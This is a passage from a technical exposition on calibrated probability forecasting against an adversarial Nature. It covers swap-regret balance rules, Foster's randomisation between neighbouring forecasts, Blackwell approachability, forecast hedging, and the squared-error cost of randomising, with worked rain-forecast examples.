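Suppose the forecaster shifted a little probability from each value to its better replacements, in proportion to the regrets. Every value would gain as much probability as it lost, so the distribution would stay the same, and so would the expected loss, whether or not it rained. The next round therefore adds no expected regret, on average over these replacements.

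Let L(p) be the squared error that forecast p would have in the next round. The regret S(p → p′) changes only if the forecaster draws p, and then it changes by L(p) − L(p′). Its expected change is therefore w(p) × [L(p) − L(p′)]. When this is multiplied by the current positive regret S⁺(p → p′) and summed over all pairs, each L(p) is multiplied by the flow out of p minus the flow into p, which is zero. Nature's choice affects only the values of L, so the sum is zero for either outcome.

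The example confirms this. The flow in the table is the draw probability times the regret.

| Replacement | Regret | Flow | Change if drawn and it rains | Change if drawn and it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.516 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 → 1 | 6 | 3.221 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 → 0 | 12 | 1.516 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 → 0.5 | 13.5 | 1.705 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

Multiplying each flow by the change for rain and adding the results gives 1.137 + 0.805 − 1.516 − 0.426 = 0. For a dry day, the sum is −0.379 − 2.416 + 1.516 + 1.279 = 0.

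Individual regrets can still grow. If it rains, the regret for saying 0 instead of 0.5 rises by 0.25 on average (0.337 × 0.75). The rule controls the sum of the squares of the positive regrets, in which large regrets count most. If a regret x changes by d, its square changes by 2xd + d². The balance makes the 2xd terms cancel on average, leaving only the small d² terms. In the example, the sum of squares starts at 382.5 and rises on average by 0.36 if it rains and by 0.52 if it does not. If the forecaster instead drew the three values with equal chances, a dry day would raise the sum by 11.7 on average.

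*Calibration and Internal no-Regret with Partial Monitoring* (Perchet, 2010) presents the argument geometrically, following the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. The regrets are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each pair of forecasts. The forecaster wants this point, divided by T, to be close to the region where no coordinate is positive. The balance condition makes the expected step perpendicular to the direction leading away from that region. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step at a right angle increases the squared distance only by the square of its length, which has a fixed limit.

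With m grid values, one draw changes at most m − 1 regrets, each by at most 1. The expected sum of squared regrets therefore grows by at most m − 1 per round, reaching at most (m − 1)T after T rounds. Each regret is then at most √((m − 1)T) on average. Dividing by T gives a bound per round that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

In the example, the largest regret starts at 13.5, or 0.135 per round. After another million rounds, the expected sum of squares is at most about two million, so the expected size of the largest regret is at most about 1,414, or 0.0014 per round.

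Swap regret adds the largest regret from each of the m forecasts, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its expected value is less than m√T. For a grid of tenths and a million rounds, this bound is 11,000, or 0.011 per round. Adding the grid term of 0.0025 gives an expected K of at most 0.0135. That allows an average error of up to about 0.12, compared with 0.01 in the minimax argument, though the forecaster may do much better than this upper bound.

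### Counting draws or probabilities

The example counts how often the forecaster used each value, as Perchet does. Foster and Vohra instead divide every round among the bins according to the draw probabilities. If the forecaster draws 0 with probability 0.337, the bin for 0 receives 0.337 of the round, whichever value comes up.

As a result, the regrets do not depend directly on the random draws. The outcomes determine every distribution the method uses, so the bound on the regrets holds with certainty rather than on average. Foster and Vohra show that no regret exceeds √(2mT), which is slightly more than the bound above because their calculation is less tight. The draws can still affect the regrets indirectly if Nature chooses later outcomes in response to them, but the bound holds for every sequence of outcomes.

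Calibration, however, concerns the forecasts actually announced, so the proof must show that the real bins come to resemble the fractional ones. Foster and Vohra cover this step only briefly in their appendix. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi fill it in using a law of large numbers that allows each round to depend on the past. For every grid value, the difference between the fraction of the T rounds in which it was announced and its average draw probability tends to zero with probability one, and the same holds for the rainy rounds in each bin. The difference between the two versions of K therefore also tends to zero with probability one.

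The 1997 theorem states that the calibration error tends to zero in probability, which is weaker than almost sure convergence. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's proof shows that K almost surely falls to the level of the grid term and stays there, even against an adaptive Nature.

### Other algorithms for the same goal

The cancellation works for any losses, so the rule can be used for any repeated decision with finitely many options. Researchers have since found other ways to keep swap regret small. Hart and Mas-Colell proposed a simpler procedure that needs no matrix inversion, but according to Foster and Vohra, it does not guarantee low regret for every replacement, so it cannot be used instead of the balance rule in a proof of calibration.

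In 2007, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published a more modular algorithm, which Fishelson and colleagues describe. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each grid value. The algorithm for 0.3, for example, outputs a distribution over replacements for 0.3, and its regret is measured only against the best single replacement. Together these distributions define a random walk on the grid, and the forecaster draws from the distribution that the walk leaves unchanged. The swap regret is the sum of the ordinary regrets of the separate algorithms. Ignoring logarithms, it grows at most like √(mT), compared with m√T in the calculation above.

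Neither algorithm uses the fact that grid values are numbers, so both treat 0.30 and 0.31 as no more alike than 0 and 1. Fishelson and colleagues change the separate algorithms so that each one adjusts a number between 0 and 1 in small steps and then rounds it at random to the grid. This uses the curvature of squared error and ensures that T × K grows no faster than about T^(1/3).

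## Hiding only the last digit: randomising between two neighbouring forecasts

Foster and Vohra's balance rule may draw a forecast of 0 on one day and 1 on the next, even though the record has hardly changed. Foster's 1999 algorithm randomises only between two neighbouring grid values, such as 0.35 and 0.45. In his words, "the randomization only hides the last digit of the forecast". The algorithm also replaces the system of linear equations with a single division.

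### Keeping each bin in order

Foster borrows a method from psychologists, who sort people's forecasts into ten equal intervals and judge each interval by its midpoint. His forecaster uses m equal intervals. Interval i runs from (i − 1)/m to i/m, and the only forecast allowed in it is its midpoint, M(i) = (2i − 1)/(2m).

A bin is in order if the frequency of rain in it lies inside its interval. Suppose that after T rounds bin i contains n(i) rounds with a frequency of rain of f(i). Its deficit and excess are

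d(i) = (n(i)/T) × ((i − 1)/m − f(i)) and e(i) = (n(i)/T) × (f(i) − i/m).

The deficit is positive if it rained too rarely for the interval, and the excess is positive if it rained too often. They are never both positive. A bin is in order if neither is positive, and an empty bin counts as in order.

Each round, the forecaster does the following:

1. If some bin is in order, state its midpoint.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring bins, i − 1 and i, such that the lower one has an excess and the upper one a deficit. State M(i − 1) with probability d(i)/(d(i) + e(i − 1)), and M(i) with the remaining probability.

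The forecaster randomises only when every bin is out of order. If it rains every day, each lower bin goes out of order the first time the forecaster uses it. The top bin never goes out of order, so the forecaster ends up stating its midpoint every day without randomising.

Take m = 2, so that the forecasts are 0.25 and 0.75, with this record after 100 rounds:

| Forecast | Interval | Rounds | Rainy days | Rainy days that would be in order | Imbalance |
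|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | 40 | 28 | 0 to 20 | 8 too many |
| 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 | 60 | 18 | 30 to 60 | 12 too few |

Dividing by 100 gives an excess of 0.08 for the lower bin and a deficit of 0.12 for the upper one. The forecaster therefore states 0.25 with probability 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6, and 0.75 with probability 0.4.

### Why there is always such a pair

Suppose no bin is in order, so each has either an excess or a deficit. The lowest bin must have an excess, because its interval starts at 0 and no frequency is below 0. The highest bin must have a deficit, because its interval ends at 1 and no frequency is above 1. Going up from the lowest bin, there is therefore a first bin with a deficit. The bin just below it has an excess, so these two bins are the pair.

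### Why the pair is enough

The two bins share a boundary, 0.5 in the example. The lower bin's excess is its number of rainy days minus half its rounds, and the upper bin's deficit is half its rounds minus its number of rainy days. A rainy day adds 0.5 to the excess if the forecaster says 0.25, and takes 0.5 off the deficit if the forecaster says 0.75. A dry day changes the same quantity by 0.5 in the opposite direction.

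| Forecast | Probability | Imbalance | Change if it rains | Change if it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 8 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 12 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

To find the expected drift, we weight each change by its probability and by the size of the imbalance, as in the proof for the balance rule. The expected drift is 0.6 × 8 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 12 × 0.5 = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 if it rains and −2.4 + 2.4 = 0 if it stays dry.

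The same happens for any pair of neighbouring forecasts. If b is the shared boundary and y the outcome, the excess changes by y − b when the forecaster draws the lower value, and the deficit changes by b − y when the forecaster draws the upper one. These changes are equal and opposite, so the same probabilities cancel them whichever outcome occurs. The bin with the larger imbalance must get the smaller probability, so the formula for the lower bin's probability uses the upper bin's deficit.

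Zero drift keeps the sum of the squared imbalances from growing quickly. In the example this sum is 8² + 12² = 208, and its expected value after the next round is 208.25, whether or not it rains. No round adds more than 1 on average. This holds even without a draw, because a bin that is in order can end up at most one day outside its interval. After T rounds the expected sum of squares is therefore at most T, and by Cauchy–Schwarz the expected total imbalance of the m bins is at most √(mT).

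A bin in order can still be off by half the width of its interval, since the forecast is the midpoint. The expected average error is therefore at most

1/(2m) + √(m/T).

With ten intervals and a million rounds, this bound is 0.053, compared with 0.12 for the balance rule on a grid of tenths. With 100 intervals it is 0.015. The best choice of m is about T^(1/3), which makes the cumulative error at most 1.5 × T^(2/3). Hart's minimax proof gives the same exponent, but this method also gives the forecaster a rule to follow.

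### A slip in the printed rule

The rule as printed in Foster's paper has its indices one place too high. When bin i has a deficit and bin i − 1 has an excess, the printed rule has the forecaster randomise between M(i) and M(i + 1). In the example, i is 2, so the forecasts would be M(2) = 0.75 and M(3) = 1.25, and 1.25 is not a probability. The last lines of Foster's proof use the correct pair, M(i − 1) and M(i). They set the probability of forecasting M(i), multiplied by d(i), equal to the probability of forecasting M(i − 1), multiplied by e(i − 1), which gives the rule stated above.

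Carvajal (2009), in *Statistical calibration*, corrected the rule and called the difference subtle but not trivial. A footnote in the online version of that paper corrects another typo, which appeared in the same formula when the journal published it.

### Blackwell's approachability theorem

Foster did not need the calculation with sums of squares, because a general theorem already covered it. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, considered repeated games in which the payoff in each round is a list of numbers instead of a single number. One player wants the average of these lists to approach a target set, and the opponent tries to prevent this. The target set must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points.

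In a single round, a player who has a good reply to each of the opponent's moves may still have no move that works against all of them. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives the example of a game in which the player and the opponent pick numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and the player's target is x = y. A player who knows y can copy it, but no x chosen in advance works against every y. Over T rounds, however, a player who always copies the opponent's previous number keeps the average of x within 1/T of the average of y.

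Blackwell proved that this holds in general. The player can make the average payoff approach a closed convex target exactly when, for every mixed move the opponent might announce, the player has a reply that puts the round's expected payoff in the target.

In Foster's version of the calibration game, each round's payoff is a list of 2m numbers recording how much the round adds to the excess and the deficit of each bin. The target is the set of lists with no positive numbers. If Nature announces that the chance of rain is q, the forecaster replies with the midpoint of the interval that contains q. On average, this adds nothing positive to that bin's excess or deficit and does not change the other bins, so the average payoff lies in the target and the forecaster can approach it. Hart's proof also begins with a forecaster who rounds a known q, but then applies the minimax theorem to the whole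 game at once.

Blackwell's theorem also gives the player a strategy. When the current average payoff lies outside the target, picture a flat wall through the nearest point of the target, at right angles to the line from that point to the average. The player chooses a mixed move whose expected payoff lies on the wall or on the side away from the average, whatever the opponent does. Repeating this every round draws the average towards the target.

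For Foster's target, the nearest point is the current list with every positive number replaced by zero. The direction of the line is therefore given by the positive excesses and deficits, and the condition becomes

sum over bins of (positive imbalance × expected change in it) ≤ 0.

When the forecaster uses a bin that is in order, the sum is zero because that bin has no positive imbalance and the other bins do not change. When the forecaster draws between two neighbours, the sum is zero because the terms cancel, as shown above. Foster's rule therefore meets Blackwell's condition in every round.

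The rule is also fast if the forecaster finds the pair by binary search. Abernethy and colleagues do this in a related algorithm, which keeps a running score for each grid value and randomises between two neighbours where the score changes sign. The same search works for Foster's bins. The forecaster checks the middle bin and uses it if it is in order. If it has an excess, there must be a usable bin or pair above it, and if it has a deficit, there must be one below. Each check halves the range, so a thousand bins take about ten checks, whereas the balance rule would require solving a thousand equations.

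### Hedging a forecast against both outcomes

Foster and Hart identified a principle behind such proofs, and they call it forecast hedging. The forecaster chooses each forecast so that the expected track record can only improve, whatever the weather, apart from a small error due to the grid. The forecaster does this by making today's error tend to go in the opposite direction from past errors. Foster and Hart call "forecasting" a misnomer and suggest "backcasting", because the method repairs the record and makes no prediction about tomorrow.

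Their procedure for rain or no rain is even simpler than Foster's. It measures how far the frequency of rain in each bin, f(c), is from the forecast c itself, so it needs no intervals. The grid is 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, and the gap of a grid value c is g(c) = f(c) − c, or zero if the forecaster has not used c yet.

1. If some grid value has a gap of zero, forecast it.
2. Otherwise, the gap at 0 is positive and the gap at 1 is negative, so there are two neighbours, c₁ below c₂, with a positive gap at c₁ and a negative one at c₂. Draw between them with probabilities that make the average gap zero.

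In the earlier example of the balance rule, the forecasts were 0, 0.5 and 1 and the rain frequencies were 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, so the gaps are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.7. The forecaster therefore says 0.5 with probability 7/11 and 1 with probability 4/11, since 7/11 × 0.4 = 4/11 × 0.7. Unlike the balance rule, this procedure never selects 0 here.

The track record here is T × K, the squared gaps added up over all 100 rounds, which comes to 25.9. On average, the next round lowers it by 0.020 if it rains and by 0.012 if it is dry. To see why, suppose the forecaster states c and the outcome is y. Then T × K changes by

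2g(c)(y − c) − g(c)²,

plus a correction of at most 1/(n(c) + 1), which becomes negligible as the bin fills up. Because the average gap is zero, y drops out of the expected value of the first term. What remains is the average size of the gap, divided by N. The expected change is therefore the average of |g|/N − g², which is negative whenever both gaps are larger than the grid spacing 1/N.

If the gaps are smaller, the record can get slightly worse, but |g|/N − g² is never more than 1/(4N²). In the long run, the expected K is therefore at most 1/(4N²), and the expected average error is at most 1/(2N). For a grid of tenths, this bound on the average error is 0.05, and adding up the corrections for a million rounds raises it only to 0.052.

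No method can guarantee a smaller error on this grid, because the chance of rain may lie halfway between two grid values. Foster and Hart also describe a version that uses the number of surplus rainy days in each bin instead of the frequency. It doesn't require dividing by n(c), but its guaranteed error is larger, on the order of 1/√N.

### Rounding a published forecast at random

The random choice between neighbouring forecasts can also be made after a forecast is published. In Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, an algorithm publishes a single number each day without any randomness, and each listener randomly rounds it in private. If the published forecast is 0.8606, a listener who wants two decimals uses 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 otherwise. The probabilities are always chosen so that the rounded forecast equals the published one on average.

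The listener's rounded forecasts are calibrated up to a small error, which shrinks if the listener keeps a third decimal. Nature may know the published number before choosing the weather, and the only thing it does not know is whether the listener will round that number up or down. Kakade and Foster point out that the calibration holds even if Nature is hostile and almost knows the forecast.

Rounding does not make every forecast calibrated. If the published number is 0.501 every day and it rains every day, the listener will round to 0.50 on some days and 0.51 on others, and both forecasts will be far too low. Rounding works for Kakade and Foster's published forecasts because they already satisfy a weaker definition of calibration. This definition judges nearby forecasts together, and a forecaster can satisfy it without randomness.

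The listener's random rounding turns the weaker property into the ordinary one. The chance of rounding to 0.87 is zero for a published 0.86, rises steadily to 1 at 0.87 and falls back to zero at 0.88. The days rounded to 0.87 are therefore a random sample of the days with forecasts near 0.87, and days with closer forecasts are more likely to be included. The weaker definition requires the errors to cancel under all gradual weightings of this kind, so by the law of large numbers they nearly cancel in the sample too. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) gives a simplified version of the procedure, which rounds to an equally spaced grid.

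Foster and Hart's procedure can also be seen as random rounding. In their example, a straight line joining the gaps of 0.4 at 0.5 and −0.7 at 1 crosses zero at about 0.682. This is also the mean forecast, and the draw rounds it to 0.5 or 1. Rounding adds up to a quarter of the squared grid spacing to the expected squared error, but the draw is still needed. Mannor and Stoltz explain that announcing 0.682 itself would make the rule deterministic, and Nature could then defeat it. The argument relies on the draw putting the day into one of the two bins whose errors that day is meant to offset, and a forecast of 0.682 would go into neither.

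Newer algorithms still randomise between neighbouring forecasts. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) gives one that never randomises over more than two adjacent grid values. It uses a different measure, the step calibration error, and keeps the expected error to at most the order of √(T log T), even against an adaptive Nature.

### Three or more outcomes

With more than two outcomes, the forecasts no longer lie on a line, so the forecaster cannot look for the point where an excess changes into a deficit. Mannor and Stoltz instead apply Blackwell's theorem directly, in a proof of about ten lines that works for any finite number of outcomes. They choose a grid of probability distributions so that every distribution is within ε of a grid point. The payoff is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, entered in the bin for that forecast, and the target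 is the set of payoffs whose total error is at most ε. If Nature announced its probabilities for the round, the forecaster could reply with a grid point within ε of them, which would put the expected payoff in the target. By Blackwell's theorem, an ε-calibrated forecaster therefore exists.

This proof is shorter than Foster's, but the resulting algorithm needs more computation. Each round, the forecaster must find the point of the target nearest to the current record, then solve a linear program for the distribution of the draw. For A outcomes, the computing time per round grows roughly as (1/ε)^(A+1). With ε = 0.1, going from two outcomes to five multiplies the time by about a thousand. The linear program also does not guarantee that the forecasts in the draw are close together.

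Kakade and Foster's rounding randomises only among nearby forecasts. With three outcomes, such as rain, snow and dry weather, the possible forecasts form a triangle, which they divide into many small triangles. The listener finds the small triangle that contains the published forecast and picks one of its corners at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average is the published forecast. Foster and Hart likewise prove that a draw among n nearby grid points is enough for n outcomes. Finding these points requires computing a fixed point in each round, a type of problem researchers believe is much harder than linear programming.

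## What the noise costs in squared error

Each random draw adds its variance to the forecaster's expected squared error. The variance is tiny when the draw is between neighbouring forecasts. Randomising can also mix rainy and dry days in the same bins, which raises the refinement score R.

### The variance of the draw

Let X be the forecast drawn in a round, m the mean forecast and y the outcome. Writing X − y as (m − y) + (X − m) and squaring gives

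(X − y)² = (m − y)² + 2(m − y)(X − m) + (X − m)².

Nature chooses y without seeing the draw, so y is the same whichever value X takes. The middle term therefore averages to zero, and the last term averages to the variance of the draw:

expected squared error = (m − y)² + variance of the draw.

This identity holds in every round, whether or not it rains. The forecaster's expected B therefore equals the B of the mean forecasts on the same outcomes plus the average variance of the draws. This is still true on average over the whole game if an adaptive Nature lets earlier draws influence later outcomes, because the identity holds in each round given the record so far.

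In the earlier example of Foster and Vohra's balance rule, the forecaster drew 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 0.337, 0.537 and 0.126, so the mean forecast was 0.395.

| Outcome | Squared error of the mean forecast | Expected squared error of the draw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.366 | 0.471 | 0.105 |
| Dry | 0.156 | 0.261 | 0.105 |

An addition of 0.105 is large, given that a forecaster who says 0.5 every day has a squared error of only 0.25.

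Drawing between two neighbouring grid values adds much less squared error. If the grid spacing is δ and the forecaster picks the upper value with probability w, the variance is w(1 − w)δ², which is at most δ²/4. This maximum is 0.0025 for a grid of tenths and 0.000025 for a grid of hundredths.

Among draws on the same grid with mean m, the variance is smallest when the draw uses only a and b, the grid values on either side of m. No grid value lies between them, so (X − a)(X − b) is never negative. Taking its average shows that the variance is at least (m − a)(b − m), and a draw that uses only a and b has exactly this variance. In the example, a draw between 0 and 0.5 with a mean of 0.395 would have a variance of 0.042, so the balance rule's variance is two and a half times the minimum.

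### Other losses

Jensen's inequality extends the comparison to every loss that is convex in the forecast. For such a loss, the average loss over the draws is at least the loss at the average forecast. One example is the logarithmic loss, which for a forecast p is −ln p if it rains and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. A forecaster who tosses a fair coin between 0.4 and 0.6 has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.714, while one who always says 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. The balance rule does far worse under this loss because it sometimes forecasts a zero chance of rain, and if it then rains the loss is infinite.

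Replacing each random forecast by its mean never increases the expected squared error. Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2024) use this fact in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* to simplify their proof that, in the worst case, any forecaster's total squared error exceeds that of the best constant forecast by at least the order of log T. It lets them consider only forecasters who do not randomise.

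Some proper scoring rules are not convex. Luo and colleagues mention the spherical loss, which is minus the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability of rain. If it rains, a forecast of 0.25 has a loss of −0.316, while choosing 0 or 0.5 with equal probability has a lower average loss of −0.354. If it is dry, the random choice has the higher average loss. Under such a scoring rule, the mean forecast can therefore have a higher loss than the random one on some sequences.

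### A Nature that reacts to the mean

Nature can compute the mean forecast before each round. Suppose it applies Dawid's rule to that mean, so it rains exactly when the mean is below 0.5.

The mean forecasts then fail under that rule, as every deterministic forecaster does. Their squared error is at least 0.25, all of it from miscalibration, and R = 0.

By the variance identity, the random forecasts also have an expected squared error of at least 0.25. The variance of outcomes that are 0 or 1 is at most 0.25, so R is at most 0.25 and B = K + R is at most 0.25 + K. If the forecaster is calibrated, K is close to zero, so B and R are both close to 0.25.

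For example, let the forecaster draw 0.45 or 0.55 every day with nearly equal chances. On odd days 0.45 has a 51% chance, so the mean forecast is 0.499 and it rains. On even days 0.55 has a 51% chance, so the mean is 0.501 and it stays dry. In the long run the scores are:

| Forecast | K | R | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (0.499 or 0.501) | 0.2510 | 0 | 0.2510 |
| Draw (0.45 or 0.55) | 0.0036 | 0.2499 | 0.2535 |

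The noise adds only 0.0025 to the squared error. Its main effect is to move the error from K to R, because it improves the labels of the bins by removing almost all the information in them. A listener who noticed that it rains when the mean forecast is 0.499 and stays dry when it is 0.501 could predict the weather perfectly. The drawn forecasts are almost useless for this, since it rains on 51% of the days with a forecast of 0.45 and on 49% of the others.

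The forecaster could not have used that information anyway, because Nature would react to any new mean forecast. Every forecaster facing this Nature has an error of 0.25.

Nature can choose its whole sequence in advance, without watching the game, by a method that Ji and Gu (2026) describe in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*. Before the first round, Nature simulates the game, replacing each forecast with its average over the forecaster's internal randomness, given the outcomes so far. Applied to the rule above, this method produces, for any forecaster, random or not, a fixed sequence on which the expected squared error is at least 0.25 in every round.

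Noise can also destroy information that the forecaster could have used. Suppose dry days (0) and rainy days (1) alternate, and a forecaster tosses a fair coin each day to choose between 0 and 0.5 on dry days and between 0.5 and 1 on rainy days. This forecaster is calibrated in the long run, because it never rains when the forecast is 0, always rains when it is 1, and rains half the time when it is 0.5.

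| Forecast | K | R | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (0.25, 0.75, …) | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Draw | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Here the draw doubles the squared error. The mean forecasts are miscalibrated, but changing 0.25 to 0 and 0.75 to 1 would make them perfect. No relabelling can improve the draws, because the 0.5 bin contains both rainy and dry days.

### What calibration guarantees about accuracy

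Calibration does put a ceiling on the squared error. As K goes to zero, B approaches R, and R is at most the variance of all the outcomes taken together. If ȳ is the overall frequency of rain, that variance splits into two parts:

ȳ(1 − ȳ) = R + sum over p of (n(p)/T) × (f(p) − ȳ)².

The second part measures how much the frequency of rain differs between the bins. It cannot be negative, so

B ≤ ȳ(1 − ȳ) + K.

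The first term on the right is the squared error of ȳ, the best constant forecast in hindsight. In the 100-day example at the start, it rained on 56 days, so this error is 0.2464. The two bins had rain frequencies of 0.4 and 0.8, and the difference between them reduces the error by 0.0384. This leaves R = 0.208, while B was 0.214.

The ceiling on B also limits how noisy a calibrated forecaster can be in the long run. B is the squared error of the mean forecasts plus the average variance of the draws, so the average variance is at most K plus the amount by which the mean forecasts beat the best constant. When the outcomes are fair coin tosses, the mean forecasts have no lasting advantage over 0.5, so the variance has to shrink to about the size of K, and the balance rule cannot keep scattering its forecasts over 0, 0.5 and 1.

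A forecaster who only wants to match the best constant forecast does not need calibration or randomness. Luo and colleagues' bound implies that stating the proportion of rainy days so far gives a total squared error at most 2 + 4 ln T above that of the best constant, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, the bound is about 57, or 0.00006 per round.

A calibrated forecaster may do no better than the best constant forecast, even when the weather follows an obvious pattern. This can happen with Foster's algorithm when it uses three intervals, with midpoints 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and the weather alternates between dry and rainy.

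| Round | Forecast | Outcome | Bin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | too few rainy days |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | too many rainy days |
| 3 | 5/6 | 0 | too few rainy days |
| 4 | 1/2, with probability 2/3 | 1 | in order |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | in order |

In the first three rounds, the forecaster uses empty bins, which count as in order. In round 4 no bin is in order, so it draws between 1/6 and 1/2. If it draws 1/2, the middle bin contains one rainy day and one dry day. From then on, the frequency of rain in this bin stays between 1/3 and 1/2, so it is always the only bin in order, and the forecaster says 1/2 every day. K tends to zero and the squared error to 0.25, even though the previous day's weather perfectly predicts the next day's.

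Checking calibration separately on parts of the record helps only if the parts match the pattern in the outcomes. Foster and Vohra give the example of a forecaster who always says 0.5 while the outcomes repeat 0, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means rain. It rains on half the odd days and half the even days, so the forecasts look calibrated on both groups, even though it always rains after two dry days in a row.

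A forecaster who knows a pattern can achieve a lower R. Foster and Hart imagine a place where rain very probably lasts exactly two days. After a dry day followed by a rainy one, the chance of rain the next day is 90%, and after two rainy days the chance of a dry day is 90%. If a forecaster puts these two situations in separate bins, the variance of the outcomes in each bin is only 0.09. Foster and Hart point out that a forecaster who switched to a standard calibration procedure would be ignoring this knowledge. Other methods start from an existing forecaster's predictions and are designed to keep the knowledge in them.

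### How fine the grid should be

A finer grid reduces the noise but spreads the rounds over more bins, each of which takes time to fill. For Foster's algorithm with m intervals, the bound on the expected average error after T rounds is 1/(2m) + √(m/T). The two terms are equal after 4m³ rounds, when the bound is 1/m.

| Intervals | Largest noise cost per round | Rounds until the bound is 1/m | Bound at that point |
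|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 4,000 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.000025 | 4 million | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000025 | 4 billion | 0.001 |

Making the grid ten times finer divides the noise by a hundred but multiplies the number of rounds needed by a thousand. The number of rounds grows at the same rate in Hart's minimax argument.

Squared error alone gives little reason to use a grid finer than tenths, since the 0.0025 added by the noise is 1% of the error of a forecaster who always says 0.5. Calibration gives a stronger reason, because V'yugin showed that with a fixed spacing Δ, Nature can keep pushing the calibration error back up to at least Δ/4. To make that error vanish, the forecaster has to refine the grid as the record grows, and the squared error added by the noise then vanishes too.

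### Publishing the mean or the draw

The forecaster could calculate the distribution, use the draw only to keep the record, and publish the mean. Listeners who care about squared error, or any other convex loss, would be better off on every sequence. They would also not see the forecast change purely by chance.

The mean is also safer to publish before the outcome, because Nature could already calculate it. Foster and Hart call a forecasting method leaky if its guarantee holds even when the forecast is known that early, which is not true of a calibrated draw.

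But the mean forecasts need not be calibrated, as both tables above show. Jensen's inequality does not help here, because K is not convex in the forecasts. Ji and Gu use the inequality for some simpler tests, including the overall difference between the number of rainy days and the number forecast. They note that the argument cannot work for ordinary calibration, since no deterministic forecaster can achieve it against every Nature.

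Calibration matters most to people who use the forecast to make a yes-or-no decision. Foster and Hart describe a traveller arriving in a new city who must decide whether to unpack an umbrella. If the local forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can choose the chance of rain at which to unpack it without studying the forecaster's record. That threshold might be 20% for a cautious traveller or 99% for a hardy one.

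In the example where the mean forecast was 0.499 or 0.501, a traveller with a threshold of 50% who uses the mean forecasts carries an umbrella on every dry day and leaves it behind on every rainy one. With the drawn forecasts, the traveller is wrong on 51% of days, close to the 50% error rate of always or never carrying one. The mean forecasts therefore lead to nearly twice as many mistakes, although their squared error is slightly smaller, 0.2510 against 0.2535. This happens because a small change in the forecast hardly affects squared error but can reverse the decision by crossing the threshold.

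This advantage of calibrated draws is general. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart score a forecast by the loss from the decision it leads to, and this score is always a proper scoring rule. They show that the calibration score under this loss equals the decision maker's average swap regret. For every bounded loss of this kind, this regret is at most a fixed multiple of √K. A calibrated forecaster therefore keeps swap regret small for all such decision makers at once, without knowing their thresholds.

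Even a weaker goal than calibration can require randomness when decisions have a threshold. Luo and colleagues study a loss that is −1/2 when the forecast is on the correct side of 0.5, 1/2 when it is on the wrong side, and 0 when it is exactly 0.5. If rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, the proportion of rainy days so far is above 0.5 before each dry day and exactly 0.5 before each rainy one. A forecaster who states this proportion loses 1/2 every other day, or 250,000 over a million days, while a forecaster who always says 0.5 loses nothing.

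Luo and colleagues fix this by adding a random number of imaginary rainy and dry days to the count each day. For a horizon of a million days, they add about 700 of each on average. The total expected loss is then at most about 5,700 more than that of the best constant forecast, on any sequence and for any proper loss between −1 and 1.

The choice is less stark if listeners add the noise themselves. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, consider forecasts whose average distance from a perfectly calibrated set is ε. Adding suitable noise reduces both the calibration error and the loss to decision makers to the order of √ε, and no other way of processing such forecasts guarantees a better order.

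Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, show that if a forecast is within ε of calibration, adding noise spread evenly up to σ on either side gives an extra loss of order σ + ε/σ compared with the calibrated forecasts. Too much noise makes the forecast inaccurate, and too little leaves it close to the wrong side of a threshold. The best σ is about √ε, so a forecast within 0.0001 of calibration needs noise of about 0.01.

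A listener can recover calibrated forecasts from the published mean if the method draws between two neighbouring grid points and the listener knows the grid. On a grid of tenths, a mean of 0.53 can only come from drawing 0.5 with probability 0.7 and 0.6 with probability 0.3. The listener can draw privately with the same probabilities, like the listeners in Kakade and Foster's scheme, and in the long run the listener's bins will have nearly the same calibration errors as the forecaster's. The forecaster can therefore publish the mean for those who want a small squared error and leave those who need calibrated forecasts to make the draw, provided that nobody who influences the outcome sees it. Under the balance rule, the forecaster would have to publish the whole distribution, because many different distributions over 0, 0.5 and 1 have a mean of 0.395.

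## Calibrating an existing forecaster without losing its accuracy

If dry and rainy days alternate, Foster's algorithm can end up forecasting a 1/2 chance of rain every day, because it doesn't use anything a forecaster might know about the weather. In practice, people who want calibrated forecasts often already have a forecaster, such as a weather model or a neural network, whose predictions are informative but miscalibrated. Recalibration corrects the probabilities with little added loss.

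The game is the same as before, except that the original forecaster announces a forecast q at the start of each round. The new forecaster then draws p, and Nature's outcome y may depend on q and on the whole record but not on that draw. The guarantees hold even if Nature also chooses q, so they hold even if the original forecaster is useless or hostile.

### One calibrated forecaster for each bin

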